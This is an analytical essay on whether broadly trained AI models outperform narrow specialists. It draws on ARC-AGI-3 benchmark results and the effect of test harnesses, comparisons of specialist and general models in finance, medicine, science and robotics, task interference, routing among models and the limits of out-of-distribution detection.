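Researchers can create circumstances that are in no dataset by inventing games and keeping them secret. ARC Prize did this with ARC-AGI-3, a test it released in March 2026. Its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of inputs and their outputs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle without training, and at least two of them solved it.

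ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in a turn-based game without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge of the games solved all 135.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs. For each level, the formula at launch was:

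score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score can't exceed 100%, and later levels count for more. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%. If all levels counted equally, a total of 25% could mean that the model finished a quarter of them in as many actions as the person, or all of them in twice as many.

The human figure in the formula was demanding because it came from the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. So when ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean that an ordinary person would score 100%.

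At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder reported a top score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and a revision the following month put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. These models were trained on far more text than any person has read, but that training barely helped them on this test.

A test with Duke University showed that a good score can be misleading. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a harness, software that passes a game's state to a model and the model's actions back to the game. They built the harness by hand for a game they knew, and Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game. With the same kind of help, it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. This resembles what critics say about narrow models, although here a broad model was used with a narrow harness.

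Scores rose quickly over the next six months. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What the harness changed

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces the earlier part with a summary (compaction).

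When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, it found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

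ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Neither harness included the rules of any game, so most of Astra's trouble with the standard harness seems to have come from losing track of its earlier conclusions.

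François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, drew a similar line after OpenAI published its July results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings a company offers all its customers, as long as it reports them and the cost. By this standard, the hand-built harness in the Duke test was unfair help, but the Provider Adapter was not.

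A firm that automated a job would let the system keep its memory, so 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra could do in practice. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, and between older and newer models. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, these scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for about two months.

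Astra also learned the games from little experience. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize set this baseline at the median number of actions among the people who finished a level, which is easier to beat than the second-best of ten. It had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games. Astra's pretraining was vast, but it needed very little practice on each game, so Chollet's objection to skill that comes from unlimited training data has less force here than it does against a chess program.

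Other companies have since caught up. As of late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores probably come from harnesses that preserve the model's reasoning, since the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%.

Many other broad models score far below this. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. Their harnesses may have lowered their scores, as OpenAI says happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. But broad pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can learn an unfamiliar game, even if it does well on unfamiliar static puzzles.

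### New games or new kinds of game?

A game can be new to a model even if the model has trained on others of the same kind. ARC Prize keeps the scored games off the web, but the format has been public since ARC Prize previewed an early version in summer 2025. A company could have hired people to make hundreds of similar games and trained its model on them. The scored games would then be like new varieties of apple for a fruit model trained on hundreds of other varieties.

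Claude Opus 5 was the first model to raise the suspicion that it had been trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed it after the format became public, although nobody has shown that the company trained it on such games. Guanghan Ning, who has a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were what one would expect from a model trained on data specific to the genre.

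Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, thought there was too little evidence to rule out a broader improvement. A bad result on one unusual game could be an isolated setback, and Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it did much worse overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. He expected models to learn a wider range of abstract reasoning as researchers added more unusual cases, as had happened with coding.

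Ning's forecast could support either side. If models keep improving because researchers keep adding unusual cases, sceptics can say that each success came from adding one more kind of case to the data. Advocates of broad training can reply that the additions also help with cases nobody added, as they apparently did on Witness. Coverage depends on the size of that extra benefit. If 100 new training games help a model with only 100 similar ones, its makers will never cover all the rare cases, but they might if the same 100 help with 10,000 games of many kinds.

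Astra's play is some evidence that it can combine familiar parts for itself. ARC Prize also tested it in a harness that let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find a path through the maze. It then added a program for the combat rules and another for the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. None of these ideas is new, and its training data must have included plenty of pathfinding code. But Astra had to work out which ideas this game used and how they fitted together, which is also much of what a person does in a new job.

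The games are still much simpler than a job. ARC Prize says they have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It also says it doesn't consider Astra an artificial general intelligence. In Landgrebe and Smith's terms, every game is a logic system, because it follows strict rules that a player can discover. Astra's success is therefore good evidence against the view that broad models can only repeat what they have seen, but it has no bearing on the claim about complex systems.

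### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A home is closer to the setting Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, because objects slip, drawers stick, and people leave things in odd places. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 on robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. As the company added homes to the training data, the model did better in unfamiliar homes, and eventually came close to the performance of a version trained in the test homes.

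This is encouraging for broad training because it means the robots needed less and less data from the home where they would work. A company that sells a household robot can't train it in every customer's kitchen first. But matching a version trained in the test homes doesn't mean the robots did the job well. If that version failed on a third of its tasks, a robot that matched it would also fail on about a third.

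Homes also have a lot in common. Nearly every kitchen has a sink, cupboards and plates, so an unfamiliar one is mostly a new arrangement of familiar parts. The result is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of places, such as a ship's galley in rough weather or a kitchen after a flood.

### Tests that would settle more of this

The dispute would be much easier to resolve with tests written after a model's training has ended and with a measured distance from its training data. A new test may still resemble the training data. For example, OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. That rules out training on the finished game, but the game is a sequel, and people had written a great deal about the first one, so the distance may have been small.

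Keeping tasks secret helps with the first condition. One prize-winning entrant in the ARC-AGI-3 competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games weren't a reliable guide to the leaderboard. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that when Artificial Analysis revised its index of AI models in autumn 2026 to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. Those models may have relied on material similar to the old, public tasks, or they may just be worse at handling ambiguity. Because the revision added secrecy and ambiguity at the same time, we can't tell which explains the drop.

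Distance is harder to measure because it requires access to the training data. Udandarao and colleagues could count concepts and remove similar pictures because they worked with open datasets. A company could do the same privately with its own data. It could delete every picture and mention of quinces, train a model on the rest, and then test the model on quinces, giving it a short description of them. In a second run it could also delete apples and pears, and in a third all fruit. If accuracy fell only slightly each time, broad training would reach well beyond its data. If accuracy collapsed as soon as the quinces were gone, the sceptics would be right about that kind of case. Repeating a full training run of a leading model would cost too much, but the company could run the test on several smaller models of different sizes and see whether accuracy dropped less in the larger ones.

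The test would also need many tasks at each distance. A model that fails on 3% of new tasks has about a 5% chance of solving 100 of them in a row, so even a perfect score on 100 tasks can't rule out a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a hospital.

Testing Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires a different kind of test, one where the distribution of cases can change. A hospital could freeze a model's weights in January, give it each month's new cases without acting on its answers, and compare its error rate with that of doctors on the same cases. If new circumstances are mostly new combinations of old ones, the gap between the model and the doctors should stay about the same. If the past is as poor a guide as Landgrebe and Smith believe, the model should do worse relative to the doctors each month, because only the doctors keep learning.

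## Do specialists beat generalists in their own domain?

Someone who knows exactly which job needs doing may not care much about unfamiliar cases. A bank that wants to sort customers' complaints mostly needs to know whether a model made for complaints would sort them better than a general one. Many published comparisons make this hard to judge because they change several things at once.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

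Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on 50,000 of its own complaints, and the model sorts 94% of new ones correctly. A general model with only written instructions sorts 90% correctly. The four-point difference might come from specialising, but it might also come from a better base model, the extra computing power used in training, or the labelled complaints, some of which the bank could have put in the general model's prompt. If the general model is two years old, the difference may only reflect how much models have improved since. If the specialist costs a tenth as much to run, the bank might prefer it even if the scores were equal.

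The factors to hold equal therefore depend on who is making the comparison. A researcher who wants to know what specialising adds should start from the same base model and match the data and computing power. A buyer should compare models available on the same date at the same running cost, and can ignore how they were built. Only wins by models trained from scratch are evidence that narrow data are enough, so they are worth counting separately from wins by fine-tuned models.

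### Finance and medical exams in 2023

In March 2023, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch on roughly equal parts financial documents and general text. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's results on financial tests with the ones Bloomberg had published, and GPT-4 did better on most of the tests. On questions that take several steps of arithmetic with figures from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right, against 43% for BloombergGPT.

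The two models were the same age, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and GPT-4 almost certainly used far more computing power. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether financial data help a model of a given size. But it suggests that even a company with an exceptional collection of data from its own domain couldn't match a much stronger general model by training on that data.

In medicine, a general model outscored a specialist on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The specialist, Med-PaLM 2, was a version of Google's general model PaLM 2 fine-tuned for medicine, and it scored 86.5%. In 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 scored 90.2% with no medical fine-tuning. For each question, their program added similar practice questions to the prompt, along with explanations GPT-4 had written for them. It then asked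 the question several times with the answer options in a different order and took the most common answer.

GPT-4 made about 27% fewer errors on MedQA than Google's tuned model, with an error rate of 9.8% compared with 13.5%. But the practice questions in GPT-4's prompt came from MedQA's own training set, so it was also using data from the domain, through its prompt instead of its weights. The base models also differed, and Google might have done better still by tuning one as strong as GPT-4. These results are therefore better evidence about the value of a strong base model than about the value of specialising.

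OpenAI's legal results from November 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of specialisation, because the version of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers had the same base model and date as the general version it beat.

### The case for small specialists

Much of the argument has since moved to running costs. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from a team at NVIDIA, is about agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by calling a language model and other software. It defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

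An agent tends to use its model for the same few tasks, such as extracting a date from an email or writing a database query in a fixed format. Developers write long instructions to restrict a general model to this small part of its abilities. The paper argues that a small model fine-tuned for the same tasks would be good enough and much cheaper. It says that running a model with 7 billion weights costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion, and that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours on a graphics processor.

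The paper also describes how to switch from a large model to small ones. A company first records the calls its agent makes to the large model and removes private information. It then groups similar calls, picks a small model for each group and fine-tunes it on the recorded examples. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. The company can also train the small model to imitate the large one's answers (distillation). Afterwards it keeps recording calls, and retrains the small models and the router as the work changes.

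This method depends on broad training, both because the small model starts from general pretraining and because its examples come from a large general model that was already doing the job. It also works only for common requests. Collecting 10,000 examples of a call takes ten days if an agent makes it a thousand times a day, but 192 years if the agent makes it once a week.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* responds to the objection that a large model should beat a small one of the same generation at any language task, however narrow, because it understands language and the world better. The paper argues that fine-tuning the small model or letting it reason for longer can close the gap. It adds that agents break problems into steps so simple that a wider understanding is of little use. This last point assumes that someone has already broken the problem down correctly, an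 assumption Richard Ngo doubted in the case of Drexler's services.

Another objection is that a specialist spends much of its time idle. Suppose a small model's server costs a tenth as much per hour as a large model's and can handle the same number of requests. If the small one is busy 5% of the time and the large one 60%, each request costs 20% more on the small one. The paper accepts that this could happen and says the question is still open, though better scheduling software is making it easier to share hardware between models. The problem is worst for rare domains, whose models would rarely be used.

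Some striking results in favour of small specialists come from unequal comparisons. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a general model with 350 million weights that Meta released in 2022. The fine-tuned model passed 77.55% of ToolBench, a test of using software tools, while ChatGPT, prompted to reason step by step, passed 26%. This is good evidence that a tiny model can learn a fixed kind of tool use. But ChatGPT wasn't fine-tuned for the test and was no longer close to the best general model, so the result doesn't show which model a buyer in late 2026 should choose.

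Even supporters of small models usually keep a large one as a backup. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default for most agents, with a large model for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and very long documents. A generalist would then handle most of the rare and difficult cases that worry critics of narrow models.

### Paying for finished tasks

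A model that uses fewer resources per step doesn't always use fewer per completed task. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) compares models by the energy, money or time they use per completed task, including failed attempts. In its example, a small model gets each step right 95% of the time and a large one 99% of the time, and a task fails if any step fails. On a 20-step task, the small model succeeds in about 36% of attempts and the large one in about 82%. If the small model uses a tenth as much energy as the large one per step, it uses about a quarter as much per completed task.

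On longer tasks the advantage disappears. If both models take the same number of steps and repeat failed tasks until they succeed, the two use equal amounts at a length of

L = ln(c) / ln(r₂ / r₁)

Here c is how many times more the large model uses per step, r₁ is the small model's reliability per step and r₂ is the large one's. In the example, L is about 56 steps. If fine-tuning raised the small model's reliability from 95% to 98%, L would increase to about 227 steps.

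Siraj and Barbati tested the idea with 15 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights. One task was to keep a running total of a customer's order, and the other was to change orders by calling the right tool with the right details. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion weights used a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. Their predictions fell within the observed range for 72 of the 88 points at which two models swapped ranks in energy use per completed task.

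These were artificial tasks, and Siraj and Barbati compared models of different sizes, not specialists with generalists, but the same arithmetic applies to both comparisons. It assumes that a failed attempt wastes energy but does no other harm. If a step makes an irreversible payment, the task can't be repeated until it works, and a more reliable model may be worth the extra energy it uses.

A small model's performance also depends on the software around it. According to *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), small models often do poorly in a harness designed for a leading large model. The paper studies how to adapt the harness so that it handles some of what makes a task hard. Like the hood over the supermarket's camera, this changes the circumstances to suit a weaker model. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) compared open models with fewer than 10 billion weights working alone, with tools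 and in teams. A single model with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams added overhead for little gain. This gives some reason to doubt that several small models can make up for each other's weaknesses just by working together.

In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), switching from a small to a large model raised an agent's success rate on 40 tasks by 26.7 percentage points and added about 2.7 cents to the cost of each task, or about 10 cents per additional success. With only 40 tasks, the true gain could be anywhere from about 14 to 39 points, but even a 14-point gain would be a bargain if an employee would otherwise have to redo the work.

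### Science

The best-known successes of models trained from scratch are in science. AlphaFold outperformed other methods for predicting protein structures. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind trained on decades of weather records, surpassed traditional forecasting systems, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere. No general AI model was a serious competitor at either task, so neither result shows a specialist beating a generalist.

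*Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tests large pretrained models built for three fields: genomics, satellite images and time series (measurements over time, such as electricity use). On each task, it compares these models, after fine-tuning, with a model trained from scratch on that task's data alone.

For genomics and satellite images, the researchers started with ordinary image-style networks and used a program to adjust how much of the input each layer covers and how far apart its sampled points are. For time series, they used autoregression, a method about a century old that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. Standard software usually uses only about five earlier values, but the researchers allowed up to 512.

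| Field | Measure | Best approach trained on the task alone | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics (18 tasks) | Average score (higher is better) | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| Satellite images (9 tasks) | Average score (higher is better) | 77.85 | 78.80 |
| Time series (28 tasks) | Average error (lower is better) | 0.551 | 0.538 |

The narrow models clearly beat the pretrained models only in genomics. In the other two fields, they came very close to the best pretrained models and beat most of the others. The autoregression model did this with 513 weights, while the pretrained ones had between 1 million and 385 million.

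Xu and colleagues cut the data for each task to 20%, which should have made the narrow models fall behind if pretraining helps most when data are scarce. The narrow models were still competitive, losing to two pretrained models in genomics and to one in each of the other fields. But a fifth of a large dataset can still be a lot, so pretraining might still have a bigger advantage with 50 or 100 examples.

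Most of the pretrained models were fairly narrow, trained only on DNA or only on satellite images. The study therefore shows that pretraining within a field often added little, but it doesn't show much about a model trained on text, code and pictures of all kinds. One model in the satellite test was trained on ordinary photographs, and it scored only about two points below the best satellite model.

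The content of pretraining data can matter more than the amount. In the genomics results, two models of the same size differed only in their training data. The model trained on 174 billion letters of DNA from many species scored 0.700, while the model trained on about 20.5 trillion letters from many people scored 0.625, despite having over a hundred times as much data. This fits the theory that the variety of the training tasks matters. Another human genome adds little because human genomes are nearly identical.

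Newer weather models make the comparison between specialists and generalists less clear-cut. Cristian Bodnar and colleagues introduced Microsoft's Aurora in 2024. Developers first train it on many kinds of weather and climate data, then fine-tune it for tasks such as forecasting air pollution or ocean waves. Aurora is broader than a model built for one forecasting task, but it still covers only the atmosphere and the sea. In practice, scientists often choose between a model for one task and a model for one field.

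Some claims for narrow scientific models are not based on any comparison with a general model. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* reports that its beam-analysis model, with 37.5 million weights, always produced answers with a valid structure, but those answers could still contain wrong numbers. The paper describes general models as unreliable at such calculations but doesn't compare one with its own model. A fair comparison would use a general model that can run engineering software. Such software generated the examples the beam model learned from, so a general model could run the original calculation instead of imitating it.

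### Robots

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compares narrow and broad robot policies, which are models that turn what a robot senses into movements. The researchers trained the narrow policies from scratch, each on a single task such as turning a mug the right way up. They trained a broad policy of the same design on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which combined public data with their own data from more than 500 tasks, and then fine-tuned copies of it on single tasks. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots, and the people running the trials didn't know which policy was in control.

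On tasks included in the broad policy's pretraining, the fine-tuned copies did best overall. On 3 of 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions, they were significantly better than the policies trained from scratch, and on one they were worse. When the researchers changed the conditions, the fine-tuned copies were better on 10 tasks and worse on one. So broad training helped most when conditions differed from those in the robot's demonstrations. On new tasks, the fine-tuned copies also needed fewer demonstrations to match policies trained from scratch.

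Without fine-tuning, the broad policy was no better than the policies trained from scratch in any of eight comparisons on real robots, and it was significantly worse in three. The team later found a mistake in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have hurt the broad policy's performance. Still, the best results came from training broadly first and then specialising.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (November 2026) also found that specialising helped. It tested robot policies on 100 simulated household tasks, such as cooking hot dogs and sorting books, with ten attempts at each. A bank of policies, each trained on some of the tasks, succeeded in 40.60% of attempts, compared with 27.20% for a single policy shared by all the tasks.

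The researchers say that part of this gain came from how they picked the policies. For each task, they used earlier evaluations to choose a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved at some point in training, and its settings, such as how it executes its planned movements. The shared policy used one checkpoint for every task. To separate the effects, researchers could let the shared policy use its own best checkpoint and settings for each task, and give it as many weights and as much training as the whole bank. The paper leaves tests with matched numbers of weights and computing power for later.

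These specialists had also learned from broad data. In a separate test on 12 of the tasks, a policy that started from a general vision and language model succeeded in 13.33% of attempts after training on those tasks. One that started from weights pretrained on movements from all 100 tasks succeeded in 39.72%. So training on the other 88 tasks seems to have helped with the 12, even though a single policy did worse across all 100.

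General models may also be catching up with robot specialists. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 public robot policies on a set of 42 tasks, without task-specific training. It was still weak at precise and fast movements, and a company would have to check whether such a large model runs quickly and cheaply enough to control a robot all day.

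### Why learning more tasks can do harm

The robot results raise the question of how one task can be good preparation for another and still interfere with it. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from finite resources gives a general reason to expect conflict. To see which task loses most, we can add numbers to the earlier example, in which pears and quinces pull one weight in opposite directions.

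Suppose a model that grades fruit has one weight, w, that sets how much yellow skin counts as a sign that a fruit is ready to sell. The best value is 1 for quinces and −1 for a variety of pear that turns yellow only when overripe. The error is the squared distance from the best value, which is (w − 1)² for quinces and (w + 1)² for pears. If the training data has equal numbers of both fruits, the average error is lowest at w = 0. The model then ignores colour and has an error of 1 on each fruit, whereas two separate models would have no error.

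If the data contain nine pears for every quince, the weight settles at −0.8. The error on pears falls to 0.04, but the error on quinces rises to 3.24. So when tasks conflict, a broad model does worst on the rare ones, which is a problem if it is supposed to cover rare circumstances.

A real network has millions or billions of weights, and the pull of each task is a list of numbers called a gradient. The gradient gives the direction in which the task's error rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If two tasks have gradients g₁ and g₂, and training takes a small step of size η against their sum, the error on the first task changes by about

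−η × (|g₁|² + g₁ · g₂)

The term g₁ · g₂ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. It is positive when similar changes to the model help both tasks, so training on each speeds up learning of the other. When it is negative, the tasks conflict, and if it is below −|g₁|², the step makes the first task worse. For example, if g₁ is (1, 0) and g₂ is (−3, 1), the first task's error rises by about 2η. Later steps can make up for a bad one, so the harm lasts only if the model has no way to do both tasks well.

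The fruit grader could do so if it had a second weight, v, and took the type of fruit as an input. It could then use w + v as the weight for quinces and w − v for pears. Setting w = 0 and v = 1 gives both their best value and removes the conflict. Scale can reduce negative transfer in this way, because a larger network has more capacity to treat tasks differently while still sharing what they have in common, such as how to recognise a stalk.

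Some evidence suggests that larger models are hurt less by training on more than one domain. In experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, pretraining on text hurt only the smallest models when Python was plentiful. But extra weights don't help if the input leaves out what distinguishes the tasks. If two labs label the same kind of dot differently, and neither the slide nor the prompt shows which lab it came from, a model of any size can't match both labs' labels. Extra weights also don't correct the imbalance between common and rare tasks by themselves, so developers may need to show the model rare tasks more often.

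Conflict between tasks plausibly explains why a single robot policy did worse than a set of separate policies, though the single policy might also have had too little training on each task. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* suggests sharing the parts of the network used for perception and prediction, while giving different kinds of movement their own smaller parts and training a router to choose between them. It also suggests distilling the specialists into one model. Either approach would produce a broad model with specialised parts, which makes it harder to judge whether specialists or generalists perform better.

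Fine-tuning can also make a policy worse. On one of the Toyota Research Institute team's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of attempts, well below both the broad policy and the one trained from scratch. In almost half the attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position. A specialist built from a good general model therefore still has to be compared with that model.

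### Which specialists win, and where

Models trained from scratch do best on scientific tasks with plentiful data and a precise measure of success, especially when the data look nothing like text or ordinary photographs. Fine-tuned specialists have the best record with robots, and they can also be the cheapest choice for short, frequent office tasks. In finance and medicine, strong general models overtook the specialists of 2023. OpenAI's legal results suggest that a specialist built on an equally strong base may well come out ahead again. Large general models do better on long tasks and on work too rare to provide training examples.

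None of these wins shows that specialists can together cover the range of real-world circumstances. The bank of robot policies was trained on 20,000 demonstrations of 100 tasks, all known in advance. It still failed all ten attempts at 20 of the tasks, compared with 30 for the shared policy. The policy for each task came from a fixed list of known tasks, so there was no way to select one for a new task.

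The researchers then added a general vision and language model with 27 billion weights to watch the robot, diagnose its mistakes and suggest corrections. A small trained component turned the suggestions into movements. The number of tasks the robot never completed fell from 20 to 12.

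## Choosing among narrow models, and radiology as the test

The bank of robot policies came with a list that matched each policy to a task. Most cases in ordinary use don't come with a label showing which model to use, so a collection of narrow models needs a router to pick the right one and a way to detect when none of them fits. Drexler's idea of matching a request to the nearest service doesn't help with detection, because there is always a nearest service, even when none fits.

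Suppose that 98% of cases have a suitable model, the router picks it 97% of the time, and that model is correct 95% of the time. The collection then handles 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 90%, of cases correctly. Out of 10,000 cases, 969 go wrong. Of these, 200 have no suitable model, 294 go to the wrong model, and 475 go to a suitable model that makes a mistake.

Building more models helps only with the 200 cases that have no suitable model, and it can make routing harder. Suppose extra models raised the share of cases with a suitable model from 98% to 99%, but the router's accuracy fell from 97% to 95.5% because it had more similar options. The total would drop slightly, to 89.8%.

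### Noticing that no model fits

Researchers call this problem out-of-distribution detection. Most methods give each input a score for how familiar it looks and reject anything below a threshold.

A model's own confidence can be a misleading score for choosing among models, because it can be high even for an input outside the model's domain. Suppose a model that knows only apples, pears and bananas gives a photograph of an apple the raw scores 9, 2 and 1. It converts these into probabilities with a formula that depends only on the differences between them, which gives 99.9% for "apple". A tennis ball might get 3, −4 and −5. The differences are the same, so the model is again 99.9% confident that it sees an apple. A common alternative, the energy score, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores. It is about 9 for the apple and 3 for the tennis ball, so a threshold of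 6 would separate them.

Real photographs are harder to separate. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, with ImageNet's 1,000 categories as the familiar ones, an energy-score threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted about 57% of unfamiliar ones.

Newer methods do much better on inputs very different from the training data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model like CLIP to compare each photograph with the names of the familiar categories and with a list of other phrases. At the same threshold, it wrongly accepted as familiar 18% of close-up pictures of textures, but 61% of the photographs in NINCO, a set chosen to resemble ImageNet's categories without belonging to any of them. Progress on such near misses is slow. *RankOOD* (2025), which compares 34 methods, improved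 the main measure for near misses on one standard dataset by half a percentage point, which was enough to set a record.

A collection of narrow models would often face near misses, since a quince is likely to be sent to the pear model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives visually similar medical conditions as an example of an even finer distinction.

We can add such a detector to the collection above. If the 200 cases without a suitable model are near misses, the detector catches 78 of them and lets 122 through. It also rejects 490 of the 9,800 cases that do have a model. A person then has to look at 568 cases, of which only 14% really lacked a model. The number of wrong answers that nobody gets a warning about falls from 969 to about 853. (This assumes that the detector is no more likely to reject cases the models would get wrong. In practice it probably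 would be, which would help somewhat.)

A broad model may be an unreliable gatekeeper for narrow ones. *ICONIC-444* (2026) concludes that CLIP and similar models can't serve as a universal detector, because they fail on specialised data that their training didn't cover. The paper uses a collection of 3.1 million industrial images. On a task involving almonds, detectors based on CLIP generally did worse than specialised detection methods.

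Detectors also have theoretical limits. A detector's training data normally contains only familiar inputs, so the learner has to guess what unfamiliar ones will look like. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably in general. If some quinces look exactly like pears in a photograph, no rule can sort all the fruit correctly, and the learner can't tell from the training data how common such quinces will be.

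*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) includes an easier case, in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs never look alike and the number of possible inputs is finite. Detection is then learnable, but only if the learner can represent practically every possible way of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. One method that works is Hutter's lookup table, which accepts the inputs in the training data and rejects everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it rejects every familiar one missing from that data. The missing mass is the share of familiar inputs rejected this way.

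Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish between a uniform guarantee, where one number of examples is enough for every problem, and a weaker guarantee, where the number can vary with the problem. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker guarantee, but a developer would still not know how many examples a particular problem needs.

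### Routers between models and inside them

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used a router to send each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. The router broke for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. But both models were general, so a misrouted question usually still got a sensible answer. A router like this mainly saves time and money. Misrouting is much more serious among narrow models, because a model that grades fruit can't produce even a poor translation.

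A router can improve accuracy more when the models fail on different cases. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right 96% of the time. If they always fail together, even a perfect router is right only 80% of the time. To reach 96%, the router would have to pick the correct model whenever only one is right, which can be as hard as answering the question.

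A mixture-of-experts model does its routing inside one network. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and many of its layers contain a set of small networks called experts. In each of these layers, a router scores the experts for the current token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token. Most of its weights are unused for any given token, so it needs less computation than its size would suggest.

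In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's experts specialize by field, as their name suggests. They recorded which experts five models used on nine sets of questions from fields such as medicine, law, finance and programming. They measured domain isolation as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between one field's pattern of expert use and the others'. It is 0 if all fields use the same experts in the same proportions and 1 if they share none.

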